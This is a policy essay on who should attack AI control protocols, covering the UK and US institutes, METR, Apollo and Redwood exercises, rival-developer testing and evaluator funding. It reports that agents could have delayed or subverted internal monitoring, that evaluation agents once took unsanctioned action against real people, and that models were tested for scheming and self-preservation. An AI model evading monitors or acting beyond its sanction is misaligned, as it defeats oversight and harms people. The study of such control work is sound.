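A public body could help by writing down what a red team should assume about a scheming model, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for attackers on power plants.

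The institute's post doesn't give the terms of its agreements with the two companies or say who could approve or delay publication. It describes the kinds of weakness the group found but gives no attack success rates for either company's monitor. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports at least stated what Anthropic could redact, so readers could allow for it.

The British government does publish broader results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the full report draws on two years of tests of leading models. These results help a minister see where the technology is going, but judging one developer's protocol requires results for that protocol.

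### When access depends on permission

Developers voluntarily let the UK institute test their models before release. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Politico story. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners got the models.

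Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners.

None of this suggests that Anthropic was hiding a weak protocol. But anyone who plans to rely on the UK institute for a particular release needs to know whether the institute will get access to the model, which may not be the developer's decision.

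The control red team may be able to do part of its work without the newest model, since it can test a monitor on attacks that other models produce. It would still need the newest model for a full control evaluation.

Public institutes can also have accidents. The AI Security Institute disclosed in an incident report that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A developer may therefore have a legitimate security concern if it hesitates to give an institute its model and the best attacks on the model's safeguards, and the institute should be able to show how it would contain both.

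### The American centre and its work with OpenAI

The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Under its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on potential safety improvements.

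OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what two governments did with the company's systems. Neither exercise was a control evaluation, as a comparison with the later British work shows.

| Exercise | Whose attack the testers imitated | What the developer gave them |
|---|---|---|
| US centre with OpenAI, July 2025 | An outsider who hijacks a user's AI agent | Early access to the ChatGPT Agent product |
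| UK institute with OpenAI, from May 2025 | A person who seeks help with biological misuse | Prototype safeguards, models without some guardrails, the monitor's reasoning, and the option of having some safeguards switched off |
| UK institute with Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by July 2026 | A misaligned AI agent | Monitors in internal use |

The US centre found a way to take over the agent's session under certain circumstances, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The UK institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

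The British exercise is a useful precedent for control, even though the imagined attacker was human. OpenAI let outsiders see how its safeguards worked, remove some of them to test the rest, and meet its technical staff about once a week. A control red team needs much the same access, plus permission to retrain the model. A developer that says it is impossible to give an outside team such access should explain why control is different.

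The tested companies also wrote the main public accounts. NIST and the AI Security Institute both referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts about the work. OpenAI's post included some embarrassing detail, so it wasn't simply publicity, but readers can't tell from it whether the institutes found anything that OpenAI left out.

The American arrangements have since become harder to assess. The centre was still working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework covers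 attacks on control protocols.

As of November, officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that described concerns about the centre's independence. The request doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but it does mean that a company or regulator that relies on the centre's work should ask who sees draft findings and who can delay them.

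A discussion draft in Congress that June would have established the centre in law and given it $300 million over three years. Secure funding would help with staff and computing power, but a centre inside an executive department would still answer to the president's appointees. GAO is better protected from White House direction because it reports to Congress, but its chatbot tests don't show that it could run a control evaluation.

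### Choosing who should build the attacks

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative) describes four ways to divide such work among governments, companies and third parties. A public institute can develop an evaluation itself, develop it jointly with contracted experts, pay a third party to develop it independently, or leave it to the AI company.

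The paper suggests that companies could reasonably pay most of the cost of evaluations, since they gain the most from advanced models. But companies have a conflict of interest whether they design, run or interpret an evaluation. The conflict is worse if a regulator will use the result, and it matters more when the risk is large or outsiders can't verify the work. The paper finds a similar problem in third parties that need repeat business from AI companies. Where both have the wrong incentives, it recommends a larger role for government bodies that answer to the public.

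The paper's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing who develops an evaluation, but the body lists eight. Its examples come from biological and cyber misuse. The eight criteria don't all support the same choice of developer when applied to building attack policies for a control evaluation.

| Criterion | What it means for building attack policies | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | The team needs good ideas about how a scheming model would attack. | Specialists, wherever they work |
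| Sensitive information | The team needs company secrets more than classified material. | Developer |
| Urgency | Each new generation of models may need new attacks. | Developer |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | The team must want to find a flaw even if that delays a launch. | Government |
| Access to the model | The team has to retrain the model and study the protocol. | Developer |
| Cost | The team needs expert staff and a lot of computing power. | Developer or a well-funded institute |
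| Expertise in the method | The team must be good at attacking AI systems. | Specialists, wherever they work |
| Ease of verification | Nobody can easily tell whether the team missed a better attack. | Government |

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a two-step process rather than counting the rows, which would favour the developer. The decision-maker first identifies which actors are capable of developing the evaluation, then chooses the most suitable of them based on who would be quickest and who is independent enough for a risk of that importance. If a capable actor's interests differ from the public's, the decision-maker should also ask whether a public body could detect a bad evaluation, and how long that would take.

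A developer usually passes the first step for attack policies and would often be the quickest choice. But it does badly on verification, so by the paper's reasoning, its conflict of interest should count heavily against letting it do the job alone.

One of the paper's examples is fairly close to a control evaluation. It uses attacks that require extensive access to a model to test whether the model would give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues assign this test to public institutes because the potential harm to the public is large and the work may need classified information. Control evaluations also involve large potential harm and require extensive access, but they usually don't need classified information, so the case for keeping them entirely inside government is weaker.

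Joint development suits control evaluations better. The institute could choose which attacks to try, keep the records and bring in outside specialists, while the developer's engineers retrain the model and explain the systems. This keeps most of the benefit of the developer's knowledge without letting the developer decide when to stop looking for attacks.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Joint work takes coordination, according to the paper, and engineers who help prepare an attack might tell the blue team about it, much as guards at the Y-12 weapons complex saw the attack plans before their test. The engineers who help the red team should therefore not also defend the protocol.

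An institute with too few staff could instead negotiate access for a third party. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest this partly because it could make evaluators less dependent on contracts from AI companies. They also warn against relying on a public institute alone, since a budget cut could then remove the whole system of checks.

### Whether any rule requires an attacker

The closest existing rule is the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to fall under its rules on systemic risk. Signatories have to assess several risks, including loss of control over a model.

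Under the Code, signatories test their own models and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. They also check whether their safeguards work under adversarial pressure. Evaluation teams should get adequate access, staff, computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time.

The Code requires outside evaluators unless a signatory's model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model, or the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception could matter a lot for control, because few people have the necessary skills. The Code also doesn't specifically require the outside evaluators to attack a control protocol, so a company could plausibly have them measure what the model can do and leave the attacks on its safeguards to its own staff.

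In the United States, the most developed proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It provides for two kinds of outside scrutiny. In one, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and speak to staff, neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. A developer that followed a poor framework perfectly could still get a good report.

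The very largest developers would also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". It would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and other safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses internally. It would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, and would have to describe any important limits on its access.

In a control evaluation, this organisation would be the judge. The bill assigns nobody to the red team, and its sections on audits and verification don't require anyone to attack the safeguards. The verifier could choose to attack them itself or hire a specialist subcontractor to do it. The Commerce Department official who oversees the system could also issue regulations that include attacks in the minimum requirements for an assessment, and could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

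The bill would give verifiers one strong reason to search hard, because they could lose their licence if the models they approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This threat would work best for flaws that are likely to come to light. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

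The standard that verifiers would apply leaves a lot to their judgement. Safeguards count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill sets no limit on the attack success rate. A verifier who expected large enough benefits could therefore approve a protocol with a measured attack success rate of 5%, while another verifier rejected it.

A different bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government do the testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory programme at the Department of Energy that would test powerful models before they reach the market. Developers that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would solve the problem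 of voluntary access, but would not address the risk from internal use before release.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after meeting the six companies that signed it, the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance, with a first meeting by 31 January 2027.

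| Rule or proposal | Whom it covers | What the examiner does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Evaluates the model, with two exceptions | In use, but companies choose whether to sign |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Checks compliance with the developer's own framework every year | Bill, not law |
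| FRONTIER Act, verification | Developers of such models with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Judges whether safeguards are adequate, at least every six months | Bill, not law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Tests the system for dangerous behaviour | Bill from 2025, not law |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Monitors model safety | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

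The FRONTIER Act may change before Congress votes on it. Obernolte, its Republican author, had hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in November. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

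The July version's effect on state law also matters, because a state might act first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that this version would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

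A state that tried to require an independent control red team would probably run into the same clause, since the requirement would look like independent verification. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan's reworked version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states might still be able to set stricter rules.

California has also considered rules for examiners. As introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Rules like these can help a developer's customers find a qualified examiner, but that examiner may still do no more than read documents.

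The companies that signed the White House accord will soon have to decide how much their auditors do. OpenAI will let the four outside evaluators it has linked to the accord use source code and monitoring systems where their work needs it, according to ITPro. Nothing in the White House's published summary would stop another signatory from hiring an accounting firm to read its safety reports.

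## When an outside organisation supplies the red team

A developer can invite a specialist outside group to attack its safeguards rather than only read about them. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research all took part in such exercises at Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026. Apart from the UK AI Security Institute's work on monitors, these exercises are the best public evidence of what an outside red team can do against a developer's real safeguards. Like the institute's findings, their published results don't include an overall estimate of risk.

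### Three exercises in 2026

METR's exercise at Anthropic came first. METR disclosed that a member of Anthropic's staff initiated it, separately from the assessment of four companies that METR was then preparing. David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. METR described the exercise briefly in March and published more of the findings in May.

Apollo Research tested an Anthropic product called auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent may take its next action. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the group planted failures of varying severity in real coding sessions and ran existing sets of test cases. It also replaced the agent's own behaviour with attack policies, as a control evaluation does.

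From 21 July to 11 August, Rein worked inside OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research. They mainly estimated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research on auto mode | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
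|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | An Anthropic staff member | Not stated | Not stated |
| People | One | Not stated | Two |
| Duration | Three weeks | Not stated | Three weeks |
| Access | Substantial access to relevant internal systems and information; staff answered questions | Not stated | Internal code and documents, the monitor's prompts and settings, interviews with about a dozen staff |
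| Supervision | Not stated | Not stated | Escort on site; OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises |
| Private report | 26 pages | Not stated | 61 pages |
| What the evaluators published | Short post in March, fuller findings in May | Short post in July | Short account in October |
| Who could redact | Anthropic, for the findings published in May | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Outside check of the fixes | None reported | None reported | None |

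Apollo disclosed the least about its terms. Readers can't tell whether it spent two days or two months on auto mode, so they can learn from the faults it found but can't conclude that few others exist.

METR agreed in advance to publish only a brief, high-level account, and OpenAI could redact anything it decided "in its sole discretion" was confidential or sensitive, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). METR had no right to describe what OpenAI removed, although it has had that right in some other projects. It endorsed every finding it published, but readers can't tell whether a worse one was left out. The Straits Times reported that the two groups expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

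The redactions also made it harder for the evaluators to check each other's work. The leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version of the 61-page report on OpenAI. After the Anthropic exercise, some METR staff received a redacted version of Rein's report. METR was therefore vouching for work that Rein's colleagues couldn't examine in full. Rein and Kaufman could at least check each other's work at OpenAI, but METR sent only Rein to Anthropic.

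The account of the OpenAI exercise came out 72 days after the exercise ended. It covered the monitoring up to and including 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding the system, so readers in October learned about safeguards that were three months out of date.

### What the results show

Each exercise found weaknesses, and the developers acted on at least some of them. Anthropic patched some of the faults that Rein found, one within a day, and carried out Apollo's recommendations. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every fault affecting its production safeguards, but neither group has evaluated that claim.

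In three weeks, Rein and Kaufman found faults that the systems' developers had missed. That is a good reason to invite outsiders, but it doesn't prove that outsiders are better attackers than employees. The two may have succeeded because they had three weeks to spend on nothing else. Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that OpenAI's staff had spotted one of the gaps before the visitors arrived, and fixed it during the exercise.

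Neither company has reported giving an internal team the same task, so the results can't separate the value of an outside view from the value of having a few weeks free for the work. A developer could test this fairly easily by giving two of its own engineers the same time and access, keeping them apart from the visitors, and comparing the two lists of faults at the end. If the employees found nearly everything the visitors found, the visitors would mainly be adding credibility. If the lists barely overlapped, the developer would need both teams and should expect that both had missed a lot.

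METR said that none of the faults Rein found at Anthropic severely undermined the major claims in the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. This is limited support for the monitoring, because the report also relied on evidence about what the model could do and how it behaved. Its conclusion could therefore hold even if the monitoring had a serious fault.

Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks from a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but not all of them. He suspected that the system had a number of basic faults that agents could find. He wrote that much of his confidence depended on the agents not knowing how the system worked. The agents that Anthropic was using in early March were bad at devising attacks and knew little about the safeguards. The same monitoring could be inadequate for a more capable model, or for one trained on the relevant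 code.

The exercises are also a small and unusual sample. Rein took part in two of them, and two tested Anthropic. The developers agreed to every exercise, and a company that suspects its monitoring is poor has less reason to agree, so the results may make the industry look better than it is. The exercises provide no evidence about monitoring at Google or Meta, although both companies took part in METR's wider assessment.

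Even the deep access at OpenAI had limits. According to Bot Mutiny, the researchers found that agents could have delayed monitoring for as long as they kept working, but the researchers couldn't check whether any had. An outside team in that position can report that an attack was possible, but the developer has to search its own records to learn whether one took place.

### Few people can do the work

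Outside red teams depend on a small number of specialists who have other duties. Within three weeks, METR published its account of the OpenAI exercise and two reviews of Anthropic's risk report. Since June it had also published summaries of its evaluations of two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and its president had given the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents.

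While Rein and Kaufman were at OpenAI, three more people from the same two organisations came in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood Research names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days on site in total. METR (2026) estimated that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of AI models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover.

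METR can afford more staff, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it takes time to find or train people who can navigate an unfamiliar company's code, think like a scheming model and earn enough trust to be given access. Developers want the same people for their own teams. Apollo also advertised for control engineers and researchers at the end of its July post.

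To estimate roughly when the shortage would matter, suppose the six companies that signed the White House accord each wanted an exercise like OpenAI's every quarter. Each exercise would take two people three weeks, or six person-weeks, so 24 a year would take 144. If preparation and writing took as long again, the total would be 288 person-weeks, or about six people working full time.

Six people is a manageable number, but the searches would be short. If each exercise needed six people for twelve weeks, the attacks alone would take 1,728 person-weeks a year, or about 38 people. An evaluator couldn't hire that many with experience, because few people have ever attacked a developer's internal monitoring. It would have to train most of them, and developers would have to let trainees work on their most sensitive systems.

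Scheduling could ease the problem a little. Apollo plans to run campaigns when a developer ships a new version of its monitor or when the risk from frontier models rises, instead of tying them to model releases. This would avoid a rush before each launch, and a bad result would do the developer less harm.

If the plan relies mainly on new versions of the monitor to trigger tests, a developer that leaves its monitor unchanged for a year might go a year without a test, even if a new model has made that monitor inadequate. Apollo's second trigger covers this case only if somebody notices that the risk has risen and has the authority to start a campaign.

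### Evaluators who need the developers' goodwill

METR has been frank about how its ties to developers affected its work. In the assessment that included Rein's findings from Anthropic, METR said that its need for strong working relationships had influenced both the design of the process and its judgement calls:

- Companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information.
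- METR objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

All four choices favour the companies, though none is scandalous. An evaluator should be reluctant to publish a claim that it can't defend, and companies might have refused to take part without the option to leave. METR stands by its conclusions, and the final publication didn't need the companies' approval. The option to leave is the most troubling choice, because a company with alarming results could have withdrawn without readers learning that it had ever taken part.

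METR's admission also shows why it matters who proposed an exercise. An employee who starts one at a developer has probably persuaded colleagues that it is worth their time, and may want it to go well. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to embarrass that employee. But the employee can also get answers from busy engineers and make sure the faults are fixed, so refusing such invitations would be a mistake.

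Apollo has a different tie. It develops its own monitoring product, Watcher, and plans to improve it using lessons from its red-team campaigns. Work on Watcher should make Apollo better at spotting weak monitoring, but it also gives Apollo a commercial interest, since faults in developers' monitors could help it sell its own. A developer might also hesitate to show its best ideas to a company with a monitor to sell.

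Redwood Research reviewed an analysis in which OpenAI argued that a training mistake had not made its models harder to monitor. Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis, and thanked many OpenAI staff for discussions that substantially informed the review. Such discussions help a reviewer understand the evidence, but the reviewer also hears the company's explanation before deciding whether to believe it. Redwood invited other AI companies to ask for similar reviews, and METR and Apollo ended their accounts of their work on Anthropic's monitoring by inviting other developers to get in touch. A developer deciding whether to reply can use each published result to judge how the evaluator treats the companies it works with.

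Shared ideas may be harder to deal with than shared interests. Greenblatt helped write the 2024 argument for control evaluations, and people from Apollo and Redwood helped write the outline of how such an evaluation should work. Members of these groups now supply the attackers. They know the subject as well as anyone, but they may share blind spots, as colleagues at one company do. Hiring a second group from the same field won't help much against an attack the whole field has overlooked.

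A small test from the Anthropic exercise shows how shared ideas can affect a measurement. Rein took 32 ideas for subverting the company's controls, 16 judged good by a person and 16 judged bad, and asked AI models to tell them apart. The best model got 59% right, little better than guessing. A researcher who specialises in monitoring and control got about 90% right on a sample of 12.

This is decent evidence that the models lacked judgement about attacks. But the answer key was a human opinion, so part of the researcher's high score may reflect agreement between people with similar training. A model could also lose marks for favouring an unusual idea that would have worked. Trying the disputed ideas against the monitor would show which ones work.

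A developer could widen the red team's range of ideas by adding someone from outside AI safety. People who break into computer networks for a living, or who investigate fraud by company insiders, know how an attacker with legitimate access exploits ordinary procedures. They would need a partner like Rein or Kaufman who understands how AI agents behave. This mixed pair would probably search more widely than two control researchers, even if each member worked more slowly.

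### Secrets that leave with the evaluator

AI companies worry that evaluators who work on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. Rein's two exercises show why, since he studied the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI within a few months. His experience at the first company probably made him a better attacker at the second, but he also learned things about each company that it would not choose to share with the other.

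A developer's own employees can also take secrets to a rival. If 200 employees can read the monitor's code, letting two visitors read it increases the number of people who could leak it by only 1%. A visitor may be riskier than an employee, since visitors go from one developer to the next as part of their job. But a company that already trusts 200 employees with the code can't justify excluding two visitors just because leaks are possible. It would have to explain why those two are so much more dangerous.

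Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time. Still, an organisation that keeps notes on how to defeat several developers' safeguards is an attractive target, increasingly so as it completes more exercises.

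In control work, a leak can damage the safeguards as well as the business. Rein's exercise at Anthropic produced records of agents carrying out covert attacks and a small set of attack ideas, which METR expects to be useful for improving the company's monitoring. If that material got into a model's training data, the model could learn what Rein had learned, and much of Rein's confidence depended on models not having such knowledge.

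That danger is a reason to handle the notes carefully, but a poor reason to exclude outsiders. A scheming model might read the same code, so the developer needs to know whether the protocol would still work if it did.

OpenAI protected its secrets by giving Rein and Kaufman an escort and company devices that couldn't leave the building. These precautions seem reasonable for a first exercise, but they can weaken the team. Visitors may be unable to use their own software, and they can't test new ideas after they leave the building. An escort may also learn which attacks they are preparing, so the escort shouldn't work on the blue team or report to it.

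### A rival developer as the red team

Another AI developer could also attack the protocol. It would have engineers who run similar monitoring, the computing power for a long search, and its own powerful models to help. It wouldn't need a fee from the company under test. Most importantly, it would have a strong motive to find faults, because it would gain if a competitor had to delay a launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this in 2025, when each tested the other's public models. Both published their results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and trying to preserve themselves, and for the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to bypass their safety training, made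 up facts or schemed. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could run the tests.

The exchange showed that rivals can cooperate on safety tests and criticise each other in public. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. But the companies tested how models behave, and neither attacked the other's internal control protocol. Letting a rival send questions to a public model concedes much less than letting its engineers read the monitor's code.

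Competition can quickly get in the way. In the same month, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and said that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The two companies evidently managed to separate safety testing from a commercial dispute, but the same staff and methods can serve both safety and commercial purposes, so a developer will always have some reason to suspect a rival's request for access.

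A rival's motive to find faults can also fade if the two companies test each other regularly. If a harsh public report cost its target $100 million and brought the tester $20 million in extra business, each company would gain $20 million by being harsh in a single exchange, whatever the other did. But if both were harsh, each would end up $80 million worse off than if both had been gentle.

Now let the chance of a further round always be p, and let each company threaten to be harsh in every later round if the other is harsh once. Breaking the truce gains a company $20 million now and costs it $80 million in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so staying gentle pays when

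80 × p/(1 − p) > 20

This is true whenever p is above 20%. So even a modest expectation of future exchanges could lead two rivals to go easy on each other without any explicit agreement. The sums are invented, and the companies may care about more than money. But the 2025 exchange isn't evidence against the problem, because it was the first round and can't show how the companies would behave after several.

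Companies could weaken this incentive by testing in a ring, where the first tests the second, the second tests the third and the third tests the first. No company would test its own tester, so none could answer a harsh report with a harsh one in the next round. They could still retaliate in other ways, and so few companies build frontier models that they would all soon know each other's habits.

Rivals may also exaggerate. A competitor that wants a launch delayed could present an unrealistic attack as a serious one, so somebody independent of both companies would have to judge the attacks. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators tend to be suspicious when competitors share confidential information. A control red team also needs permission to retrain the model, and a developer would be very unlikely to let a competitor do that.

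A rival could contribute without getting this access. The developer would give it a general description of the protocol, and the rival's engineers would write down how they would attack it. An outside evaluator with full access would then try the ideas and report which ones worked. The rival's engineers would be weaker than a real red team because they couldn't learn from failed attempts. But they run monitors of the same kind and know where their own have failed. They might still keep their best ideas to themselves, because an attack that works on a competitor's monitor may also work on their own.

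## Setting the red team's pay, access and right to publish

A skilled outside red team can still be underpowered if it accepts the wrong terms. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to settle such terms for embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to bring them in, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

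None of the work announced so far is a full control evaluation. But a control red team would need many of the same permissions, so these agreements are a good guide to what developers are currently willing to grant.

### Who selects the team

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the visiting team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

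A developer has good reason to check who will read its monitor's code. But if it can reject people without giving a reason, it can also remove the best attackers. Suppose two people are picked at random from ten qualified candidates, three of whom are exceptional. The chance of getting at least one exceptional attacker is about 53%. If the developer first rejects two of the three exceptional candidates, the chance falls to 25%.

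The evaluator could instead choose its own people and let the developer object only in writing, on grounds of security or a conflict of interest. The developer would then have to admit some people it would rather not have, and disputes might delay the start. A regulator could also choose the team, which would stop a developer from picking a lenient firm, but the team might not know the developer's systems.

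Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also tie up scarce specialists, and a team that depends on one developer for a whole year's work has more reason to please it.

Whoever selects a firm also has to consider its other business. On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its choice, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter asking for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

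Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had also announced that the two firms would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture that designs AI products for Accenture's clients.

Anthropic defended the choice by citing Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge should help with testing products, but it is less obviously useful for attacking the safeguards around agents inside an AI developer. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, so Anthropic could still give the control work to a firm with fewer ties to it.

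The letter's conditions don't cover every tie to an AI company. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relayed. Goodfire meets the condition on ownership, but its owners might want to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Critics of METR, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have objected to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that doesn't address concerns about friendships.

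### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that the work is too urgent to wait for them. It is also talking to METR and others about pilots they would fund themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

| Who pays | Weakness it prevents | Weakness that remains | Cost to the developer |
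|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lack of money | The team wants to be hired again | The full fee |
| Donors | Dependence on the developer's fees | Donors may have their own aims or stop giving | Staff time and access |
| Pooled levy | Dependence on any one developer | Companies may influence whoever runs the pool | A share of the pool, even in years without a test |
| Payer of any kind, by results | Lack of effort | The team looks for whatever earns most | Larger payments when the protocol is weak |

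A developer can also give evaluators computing or model credits instead of money. OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing, and says that neither depends on the results, according to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). An evaluator given as many free AI model credits as the Hugging Face investigators used may find them as hard to give up as a fee, so it should disclose them in the same way.

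A pool would be affordable. If six companies each had four control exercises a year, at $3 million per exercise, the total would be $72 million, or $12 million per company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation. Together that is about $400 million a year, more than five times the cost of this hypothetical pool. However, there is no institution to collect the money and share it out.

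Such an institution would have to assign red teams to developers itself, because a developer that pays into a pool and then picks its own evaluator can still reward leniency. Membership would also have to be compulsory, or binding for several years, so that a company couldn't leave after a harsh report. But nobody knows how much a pool achieves by itself, since the successful trial in Gujarat combined pooled funding with random assignment and repeat measurements.

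Donor funding avoids this organisational problem, and METR's exercises show that groups not paid by developers can do serious work. But a donor who cares about AI risk may prefer alarming results, and one who has invested in an AI company may prefer reassuring ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). A red team that has to raise money every few months may lose its best people between contracts.

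### Paying for successful attacks

None of these funding sources gives a red team a financial reason to keep searching. A team on a fixed fee earns the same whether it finds a serious attack or stops early, and every extra week costs it money. Balesni and colleagues wanted red teams to have a clear incentive to find weaknesses. The most direct incentive is a bonus for each attack that works.

Suppose another week of searching costs the team $40,000 and has a 10% chance of turning up a serious new attack. On average, the team profits from that week only if the bonus for finding one is more than $400,000. Once the team has found the easy attacks and the chance has dropped to 2%, the bonus has to be more than $2 million. So a bonus that motivates the team at the start may be too small by the time the search gets difficult.

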